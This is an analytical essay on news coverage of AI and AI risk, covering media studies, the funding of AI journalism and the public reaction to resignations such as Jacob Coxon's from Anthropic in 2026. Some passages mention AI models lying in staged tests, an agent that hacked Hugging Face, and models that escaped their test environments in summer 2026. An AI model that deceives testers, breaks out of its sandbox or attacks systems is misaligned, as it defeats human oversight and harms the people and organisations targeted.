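Anthropic gained more media visibility from conflict than from its long-standing message about safety. CARMA, which measures media coverage for corporate clients, reported in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that Anthropic received 4 percent of the coverage of AI firms in 2025, compared with 22 percent for OpenAI. CARMA's next report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), put Anthropic's share at 17 percent for the first half of 2026 and attributed the rise to the company's public clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls.

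Daily news also favors things that have already happened. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Ninety percent dealt mainly with the present, and only five articles were mainly about the future. This puts anyone warning of existential risk at a disadvantage, because the warning is a prediction. It usually needs an event, such as an open letter or Coxon's resignation, to make the news.

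The reporter then needs people to quote, and companies have press offices that answer quickly. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone who worked for a company, 35 cited a politician or government source, and 8 cited an activist. Executives were still the most common voices in 2026. Sanchis found that chief executives made up 30 percent of the commentators in AI coverage and other senior executives 25 percent, followed by regulators at 22 percent and academics at 14 percent. (The summary of the same report puts chief executives at almost half, which does not match the breakdown.)

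An article's tone is closely related to its choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71 percent of articles were mainly positive when everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent when no one cited did. They counted university researchers describing their own systems as having a stake, because such researchers may be seeking funding and are attached to their work.

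These figures do not prove that the sources set the tone, because the event being covered can affect both. A reporter covering a product launch will interview the people who built the product, and one covering a wrongful arrest will interview critics, but the two stories would differ in tone whoever was quoted. Journalists can also add criticism themselves. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 21 percent were still mainly negative, usually because the writer had added an unfavorable judgment. The share was 38 percent at the Times and 7 percent at the Journal.

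Finally, reporters and editors have to compress the result. In an invented example, a developer runs a new model 1,000 times through a staged task that it can finish only by lying, and it lies in 40 runs. The previous model lied in 90. The technical report includes all of this. A reporter writes in the first paragraph that the model deceived its testers, and an editor with room for eight words writes "New AI model lied to its own makers". The headline is true, but someone who reads only the headline will not learn that the lies were rare, that the testers had provoked them or that the previous model lied more. The company's press office could write "Deception falls by more than half", which would be just as accurate and just as misleading, because it leaves out that the model still lies.

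### Whether North American newspapers are unusually alarmist

In October 2026, Piper and Pearman tested whether caution about AI in North American news reflects a particular worry about AI or the way newspapers there cover everything. They collected 48,201 articles mentioning AI that 12 English-language outlets published between January 2022 and September 2024. A language model listed each article's three main topics, and Piper and Pearman kept the 8,924 articles with AI among them. As a comparison group, they drew 4,000 of the rejected articles at random, 1,000 for each region.

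Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then stated the moral of each story in one sentence, reduced it to a few keywords and rated the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Human raters checked the keywords for 100 articles and found 96 percent of GPT-4o's and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. In North American articles, words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were unusually common, while "progress" and "cooperation" were unusually rare. The shares of negative articles were as follows:

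| Region | Articles about AI | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American newspapers were more negative about AI than newspapers elsewhere, but they were even more negative in the comparison articles. Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI carried a cautionary moral more often than those published elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They concluded that North American caution about AI largely reflects a general tendency toward negative news, with a small remainder that sentiment does not explain.

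If that is right, it undermines the charge that the press is uniquely alarmist about AI, since newspapers are gloomy about most other subjects too. But the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because the researchers asked the models how each article portrayed AI, not what its general tone was. They asked the same question about the comparison articles, in which AI was a side issue or did not appear at all (the search terms also caught stories about Air India). It is therefore unclear what the 40.8 percent measures.

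The wording also affects the adjustment for sentiment. An article that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so comparing only articles with the same sentiment removes part of the difference Piper and Pearman wanted to explain. The fall from 15.1 points to 5.0 would probably have been smaller if they had used a separate measure of each newspaper's general negativity. They acknowledged that their analysis cannot establish causes.

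The study gives stronger reason to doubt that the coverage was alarmist at all. The keywords that counted as cautionary included "trust", "fairness" and "transparency", none of which suggests panic. The statistical model's coefficients also imply that about 42 percent of North American articles about AI were neutral and 25 percent positive. The other regions are not a neutral standard for AI coverage either. For example, one of the two Chinese sources was China Daily, a state newspaper.

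The tone of North American articles also varied by industry. Articles involving politics were the most negative, followed by those about media, entertainment and law. Articles about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more favorable. Journalists may be more critical of AI in media because it threatens their own jobs, although the study did not test this. Its data end before 2025, so it does not cover the events that made AI safety a political issue in the United States.

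### Which risks get reported

The risks that news outlets report differ somewhat from those that experts list. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected online articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that described at least one harm from AI and to assign each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository combines 56 lists of AI risks by researchers, governments and companies.

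Of the American articles, 37.3 percent reported socioeconomic or environmental harm, such as job loss, and 31.1 percent reported malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Discrimination, failures of AI systems and misinformation each appeared in about a fifth. The least common category in the whole sample, at 9.3 percent, was harm from the way people use AI, including overreliance.

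Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in the expert documents but higher in the news. Malicious use ranked third in the expert documents and second in the news. Only the rankings are comparable, because a list of risks is supposed to be complete while a news story describes one or two harms. Based on these rankings, newspapers seem to favor harms that readers can picture and that involve a culprit or a victim.

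The order of risk categories also varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles but 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. Malicious use was the leading category in Britain and Australia, at about 38 percent in each. The researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they had found, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so their results describe free news sites better than paywalled newspapers like the Wall Street Journal.

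Within the United States, coverage differed greatly by an outlet's political leaning. Outlets that a media-rating website classed as right-wing reported malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles and discrimination in 36.1 percent, more than outlets of any other leaning. They reported socioeconomic and environmental harm least, at 25.7 percent. The kinds of discrimination reported also differed. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of color and that chatbots favored the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. When covering failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to describe chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets tended to describe a loss of control over civilization.

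*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, asked similar questions of a larger sample. It found harms mentioned in 16,312 of 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period. The researchers started with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies, but had to add 16 categories that the articles discussed and the list lacked, including existential risk and environmental harm.

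About half of the articles that described a harm reported what the researchers called societal risks, such as economic damage and political deception. A third reported legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations. Existential risk appeared in 7.24 percent of these articles (about 1,180), or less than 3 percent of all AI articles in the sample. It was most common in Europe and the Middle East and least common in Africa. Across all countries, right-wing outlets mentioned it more often than left-wing ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). Democrats have since become the more worried party in US polls, so that difference may no longer hold in the United States.

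Environmental harm appeared in only 1.86 percent, which reflects how early these data are. By 2025 most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI's effect on the environment. The 27-country figures are also less reliable than those from the six countries. The language model that sorted the harms scored 0.90 in the smaller study, on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but 0.60 across all categories in the larger one. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70 percent of the relevant cases. Even so, the error would have to be enormous for existential risk to be the dominant subject.

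Newsrooms also assign responsibility when they frame a story, which matters for what people expect of AI developers. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal attributed responsibility for ethical problems with generative AI to society more often than to individuals. Sanchis reported that coverage in the first half of 2026 assigned responsibility for AI's future to governments and regulators slightly more often than to AI companies (35 percent compared with 32 percent). AI companies had ranked first in 2025.

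### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Coverage became much more critical in the first half of 2026, but most of it was still not negative. The broadest figures come from Sanchis, who analyzed 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets. The table compares them with the results of earlier studies:

| Analysis | Coverage | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers | July 2021–June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
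| Piper and Pearman | Four North American newspapers | January 2022–September 2024 | about 25% | 33% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide | 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide | January–June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

The studies defined a positive article differently, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. Part of the change between them may come from the sample, which grew from 37 national markets in 2025 to 45 in 2026, but a rise of 15 points is hard to dismiss. Sanchis attributed it to stories about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and the use of AI in war. In 2025, the loss of human oversight had received more attention than any other risk.

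Business news remains more favorable to AI. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and found that 47 percent were positive and 32 percent neutral. The Wall Street Journal was also the most favorable of the three newspapers in the American sample from 2021 and 2022. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of its articles, compared with 38 percent at the Times and 29 percent at the Post.

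The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards, and it listed about 19,500 by December 2026. Media attention to such events had grown, but their share of all AI news had fallen because other AI news had grown faster. The monitor also includes predictions, such as a December 1 entry on a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse.

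OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. The share of attention rose steadily for some themes, rose and fell for others, and declined for the rest. A theme's share may fall because the problem has improved, or only because editors have moved on to a newer one.

No content analysis yet measures the tone or framing of coverage in the autumn of 2026. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because Coxon resigned and the midterm campaign took place in those months. The share of stories about existential risk may have risen well above its 2022–2024 level, and the studies above could not have detected such a rise.

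### Critihype and panic

Some critics of AI journalism say reporters repeat what companies tell them. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research center on journalism, argued that industry sources lead the coverage and that journalists often accept claims about the technology at face value. He cited Canadian research that found few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies that found that coverage was mostly positive and focused on economics.

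Hype usually means inflated expectations of a benefit. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) describes it as a wave of rising expectations, often followed by disappointment. Critihype is criticism that accepts the inflated claims and makes them frightening. For example, a columnist who writes that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity has accepted the company's account of the product's power. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argued that even protesters do this when they treat "AI" as a single agent with a will of its own. In their view, such fear supports companies' claims about their products and diverts blame from the people who build and deploy particular systems. Some critics regard executives' own warnings as marketing.

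The other complaint is that reporters spread what the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls "AI panic". As Nielsen summarized her work, some journalists give prominence to claims about future extinction and so draw attention away from current problems such as discrimination. The charge of critihype, made by Luccioni and LaCroix, differs mainly in that they think the companies benefit, whereas Weiss-Blatt thinks campaign groups and attention-seeking editors do.

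The complaint about company sources is well supported, since executives dominated the quotations in 2018, 2021–22 and 2026. It is less clear that journalists simply adopt their claims. Vicsek and colleagues found grandiose language about AI in few articles, usually in a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Language about AI failing to meet expectations was more common, and more than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. This is the reverse of critihype, since these writers criticized AI for being too weak. But the sample ends five months before ChatGPT, when it was easier to be unimpressed by AI.

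João Magalhães and Rik Smit analyzed coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that extends past the release. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed and a recurring message that AI is inevitable, though its outcome is uncertain. Magalhães thought this still served the big technology companies, because newspapers gave too little space to people who reject the way companies are introducing AI. A newspaper can question every product claim and still leave its readers thinking that nobody could stop or refuse the technology. This seems a more serious criticism than saying newspapers are gullible, and it fits the tiny number of activists among the sources.

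The complaint about panic is a poor fit for the evidence on news coverage as a whole, at least until mid-2026. Few articles mentioned existential risk, and the great majority of reported harms were ordinary ones. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of established US media, found existential risk among the main fears, but alongside disinformation, job loss, bias and environmental harm. As for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

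However, the content analyses did not weight stories by prominence or audience, and this limitation helps Weiss-Blatt's case. A magazine cover story about the end of humanity counts the same as a short item about a software update, although far more people will see and remember the cover story. A few alarming stories could therefore have had a large influence despite being a small share of the total.

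### Who pays for AI journalism

In its essay on AI panic, Freethink complained that reporters rarely mentioned who funded the groups that warn about extinction. It named three billionaires as the largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune and became a convicted felon. The complaint is fair, since readers should know who funds a source, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong. Companies that dismiss the warnings have far more money at stake.

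Some of the same donors also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays for them to work at established news outlets. Its donors have included Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which Moskovitz largely funds and which also supports research on catastrophic risks from AI. In response to concerns about influence, the center says that donors have no say over its fellows' reporting and that the host newsrooms edit it. Donors could still affect coverage by increasing the number of reporters who specialize in AI risk. None of the content analyses compared fellows' articles with those of their colleagues at the same outlets, so they don't show whether the two groups' coverage differs.

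Publishers also have direct financial interests in AI companies, as customers, suppliers or opponents in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained their models on its articles without permission. OpenAI replied that the suit had no merit and that training on publicly available material is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and the Washington Post announced a partnership with the company in April 2025. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The Times, the Journal and the Post are the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

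The Journal was already friendly toward AI and the Times already skeptical in the study's articles, which date from 2021 and 2022, before the Journal's licensing deal and the Times's lawsuit. The Post was the most critical of the three, although Bezos had owned it since 2013. A newspaper's readership and editorial habits probably explain more of its tone than licensing deals do. The deals may have changed coverage since then, which researchers could test by comparing the same newspapers before and after signing.

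Ownership is a more direct form of influence. On April 2, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a daily technology and business talk show popular with founders and investors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026), this was OpenAI's first purchase of a media company, and neither side disclosed the price. TBPN joined OpenAI's strategy organization and reports to Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs.

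OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". Fortune (2026) partly defended the purchase. It accepted the concern about a conflict of interest but disputed the assumption that a technology company's show must turn into marketing, arguing that an owner with money to invest might preserve the show's quality. It suggested that the more important change was that OpenAI was now close to where people in the industry form their opinions.

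The promise will be hard for outsiders to check. Hosts can criticize their owner's products every day and still choose guests and subjects that suit that owner, and viewers do not see who was not invited. OpenAI also planned to wind down TBPN's advertising business, which would leave the show dependent on a company it covers.

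## Resignations, open letters and interviews

Since 2023, warnings about existential risk have mostly reached the news through open letters, resignations and interviews. Some have drawn far more attention than others. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, his announcement drew more than 100 million views on X within days. A similar resignation from the company seven months earlier had drawn about one million.

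### How a warning becomes a public event

Reporters cannot check a forecast of human extinction, so they judge the person who makes it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later earned him a Nobel Prize, had a record few could match. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, his interview with the New York Times made news around the world. Lesser-known people can be credible because they have worked on the systems and gave something up to talk about them. An engineer who leaves a well-paid job to give a warning probably believes it, though the warning may still be wrong.

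A warning that includes a number is easier to publicize, because the number fits in a headline and sounds like a measurement, but reports soon drop its conditions. In June 2024 Hinton put the risk at 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the views of colleagues, and said he would put it above 50 percent on his own judgment alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, linked the lower range to Hinton's 2023 departure from Google and omitted the higher figure.

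Other outlets then repeat the claim, and each reaction gives them a new story. A politician's reaction is especially useful because political reporters can cover it without judging the science. Coxon posted on a Tuesday night, members of Congress responded on Wednesday, and Anthropic's chief executive was still answering questions about it on television on Sunday.

### Letters and departures since 2023

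The view counts in this table are Lichtenberg's.

| Date | Warning | Main claim | Signatories or reach | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Developers should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,000 at first, later over 30,000 | Twelve members of the European Parliament called for a world summit on AI |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | AI as capable as people may be much closer than he had thought | Interview in the New York Times | No clear response of its own |
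| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | The risk of extinction deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds, including the heads of three frontier developers | The British prime minister said his government was looking at it "very carefully" |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | Five senators questioned OpenAI about safety two months later |
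| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 800 public figures at first | No immediate action in Congress |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views | No bipartisan response |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter on pacing AI | The US government should support tools for slowing development deliberately | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies | Some lawmakers took up the concern |
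| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million views | Members of both parties called for new rules within two days |

The view counts are not strictly comparable, because Sharma's covers 48 hours and Leike's covers two years. One person can also account for several views. *'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press story (Huamani, 2026), reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, which counts each view as a separate person. Even so, no plausible correction would close a gap this wide.

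The letters show a trade-off between a precise demand and broad support. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked for a pause that any developer could have carried out, and none did. The Statement on AI Risk was a single sentence that committed nobody to specific action, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside Hinton. The organizers said they wanted to make it easier to speak openly about extreme risks. Critics replied that some signatories were funding the research they warned about, and that companies benefit when people overestimate AI. The superintelligence statement of 2025 again made a firm demand. Its unusual mix of signatories included Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Democratic foreign-policy official Susan Rice, but no frontier developer stopped its work.

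In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) put the number at more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their warning had far less effect on politicians than one resignation did, although it came from many more people, including much more senior ones.

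### The Coxon resignation

Coxon was 27 and little known. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he had joined only four months earlier.

He announced his departure in seven posts. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and helps design its own successors. He expected such systems to be able to "hack anything" and to acquire real power and resources. He also said that his colleagues sincerely thought AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives who sounded measured in the press were afraid in private.

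In his criticism of the two companies, Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood it but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports that he also wrote that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or demand different conditions.

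Eighty-three minutes after Coxon's post about what AI developers believe, Evan Hubinger endorsed it. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Marks's colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

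Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not estimate the probability of extinction but described the current pace as "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said his job there had been to think about how to prevent such an outcome.

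People repeating these claims merged two deadlines. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Paddo's summary put Hubinger's estimate at over 10 percent "this decade", which would make the danger more urgent than Hubinger had said.

Congress reacted on Wednesday. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, and that it included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Democrats led the reaction, including possible presidential candidates Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about an agent that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

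Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, responded that the risk was "scary as hell" and that guardrails were needed, even though he wants the United States to beat China in AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

Coxon gave both senators an audience for plans they already had. Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to demand a pause. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he had also joined Representative Greg Casar in proposing a superintelligence ban the week before Coxon resigned. Common Dreams also quoted Paul Williams, who runs a policy group, as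 saying that Cruz's committee, which is responsible for technology in the Senate, had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months.

Several journalists objected that Coxon had offered no evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and argued that regulators could not act on generalities. She quoted Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had revealed no private information about the companies' practices.

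This criticism is mostly fair. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". This argument about incentives is weaker than the flat statement that neither company was acting responsibly. However, Forlini was wrong that Coxon proposed nothing, since he had raised the idea of a temporary ban. Other people could also check his claim about what AI developers believe. Within hours, current employees confirmed it under their own names, though nobody could check whether the belief was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but reported them on the grounds that the people giving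 them had seen models the public had not.

The computer scientist Cal Newport disputed the science in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, arguing that systems built on language models cannot become superintelligent by themselves. He thought the real danger came from agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision. He wanted companies to stop developing these agents, and thought they would lose almost no revenue by stopping. The revenue claim is doubtful, because long unsupervised work is a large part of what the developers hope to sell. But his reaction shows that someone can reject the extinction claim entirely and still conclude that the companies are behaving recklessly.

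On September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The day before, Amodei had published an essay in favor of slowing the pace of AI. Paddo compared the essay with Coxon's posts and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon was willing to consider a ban on improving models, and he did not think a private company should decide when to take the most dangerous steps. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and described a pace that Anthropic would set for itself while outside evaluators watched.

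### Long interviews

An interviewer can press for an answer, which a resignation post doesn't allow, but usually only a sentence or a number from the interview circulates afterwards.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Two months later he appeared on the Big Technology podcast, where the host, Alex Kantrowitz, recalled the claim accurately (The Singju Post, 2025). Fortune (2025) left out "entry-level" in its article on the interview and said Amodei had predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, a far larger number. The main challenge to Amodei in the interview concerned his motives. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had accused him of thinking that only Anthropic should build such powerful technology. Amodei said it was an outrageous lie that he wanted to control the industry, and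 he was angry that people called him a doomer.

Dario Amodei's job-loss prediction continued to draw attention for more than a year. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May 2026 he was "changing the narrative". In June he told ABC News that employment had always recovered after past innovations, but that this time the government might have to help. Good Morning America reported that his suggestions included better unemployment insurance and incentives for companies not to lay people off.

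In August the investor Gavin Baker made comments about Dario Amodei on the All-In podcast, and Amodei responded with a long post on X (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reported that he rejected the charge that his warnings about jobs and concentrated power had fed the hostility to AI. He conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that people distrusted the whole enterprise and suspected that companies or governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

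It is hard to tell whether his warnings fed the hostility. Pessimism about jobs rose among young Americans between 2024 and 2026, but they could also see for themselves how hard it was to find work.

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei on the CBS program 60 Minutes. Cooper pointed out that nobody had voted for the changes AI would bring, and asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei answered that no one had. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions, and he asked for more regulation. The program also covered his hopes, and CBS News quoted his idea of a "compressed 21st century", in which AI would bring a hundred years of medical progress within five or ten years. His remark about being uncomfortable spread further than these hopes did. Rogelberg (2025) built a story around it, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*,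 and Fortune was still running a version in February 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. This answered Cooper's question more fully, though Amodei had favored regulation before the interview.

In a Bloomberg Television interview about a week before Coxon resigned, Altman attributed some of the public's unease about AI to the industry's failure to explain the technology's future benefits, saying the industry had "done a terrible job". If Altman was right, better publicity should help. Amodei's explanation was that companies had not yet delivered the benefits, which publicity would not fix. The polls fit Amodei's account somewhat better, since wider use of chatbots had not made Americans more hopeful about AI's effect on society.

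After Coxon's posts, interviews helped keep the story in the news. Coxon told Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of current models than of companies using AI to make AI more intelligent. The same day, Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. That was the bottom of the range he had given in 2024 and matched the figure already in the headlines.

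CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) took its headline from another Amodei remark, "For too long the industry lied". In the same interview he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Five days later CBS published a poll asking whether AI would harm humans. News coverage can therefore affect what pollsters ask as well as how people answer.

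### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023 in which more senior people had said much the same thing, so something other than the argument must explain the difference in reach.

His main explanation was public anger at data centers. Polls on local data centers turned sharply negative in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. Data centers were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. Someone who objects to a data center because of electricity prices has no special reason to believe that AI will cause human extinction, but may be readier to believe the worst of the companies involved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argued that most people use AI as a better search engine but hear its builders describe it as either miraculous or apocalyptic, which makes almost anything the companies say sound suspicious.

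Forlini gave more weight to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. Earlier warnings about AI escaping human control had described a hypothetical event. By September there was a real example, and it involved acts that would be crimes if a person had committed them.

The employees' letter of July helps test both explanations. Data centers were already unpopular and OpenAI's models had already escaped, but the letter did not cause a similar reaction. The comparison is imperfect because more incidents came to light in August. Still, the public mood and the incidents probably made a large reaction possible without being enough to cause one.

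Coxon's warning differed from the letter mainly in its bluntness, the personal sacrifice it involved and the replies it received. Paddo thought the replies were decisive, because colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations. The view counts partly support this. On September 10, Hubinger's endorsement had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for Coxon's post. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once they see others doing so. That describes the junior staff better than the leaders, since Amodei had already said publicly in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The attention may also have prompted some of the replies, because employees had more reason to comment on a widely read post.

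The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others. Some join in because they take the number of believers as evidence, and others because disagreeing would hurt their social standing.

An invented example shows how little a large crowd may add. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person, thinking alone, judges it correctly 60 percent of the time. The first two people both endorse it. A third person privately doubts it, but two opinions in favor outweigh one against, so the third endorses it too. Everyone who comes later is in the same position and does the same, whatever they privately think. Their endorsements therefore add no information, and the chance that the claim is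 false stays where it was after the first two:

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent, whether ten people have endorsed the claim or 100 million.

A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. Lichtenberg accepted that it does not make Coxon more credible than Sharma or Hinton. The replies from researchers are better evidence because these researchers had seen the systems themselves, but many of them work together and have influenced one another for years. A survey that asks each person separately partly avoids this problem. Nolan cited one from 2022, before ChatGPT, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

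Cascades can also begin by accident, as when X's algorithm favors one early post, but Coxon did not rely on luck alone. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that specialize in AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This suggests that he had briefed the press in advance, as is common for planned announcements. He also resigned exactly eight weeks before the midterm elections, when politicians had an unusually strong reason to comment on a popular fear.

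Lichtenberg concluded that the Overton window had opened. The term comes from Joseph Overton, an analyst at a Michigan think tank, who argued in the 1990s that politicians can safely hold only a limited range of positions on an issue, and that this range shifts as people get used to new ideas. Human extinction was already within the range to some extent before 2026, since a British prime minister had responded to the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. Cruz's reaction is better evidence of a shift, because he had been known for wanting to go faster. But he called for guardrails, not a pause or a ban. A Republican senator could now safely say that AI might be catastrophic, but calling for a stop to its development remained much riskier. President Trump had not moved even that far. Four days before Coxon's posts, he had deflected questions about AI safety and talked about beating China.

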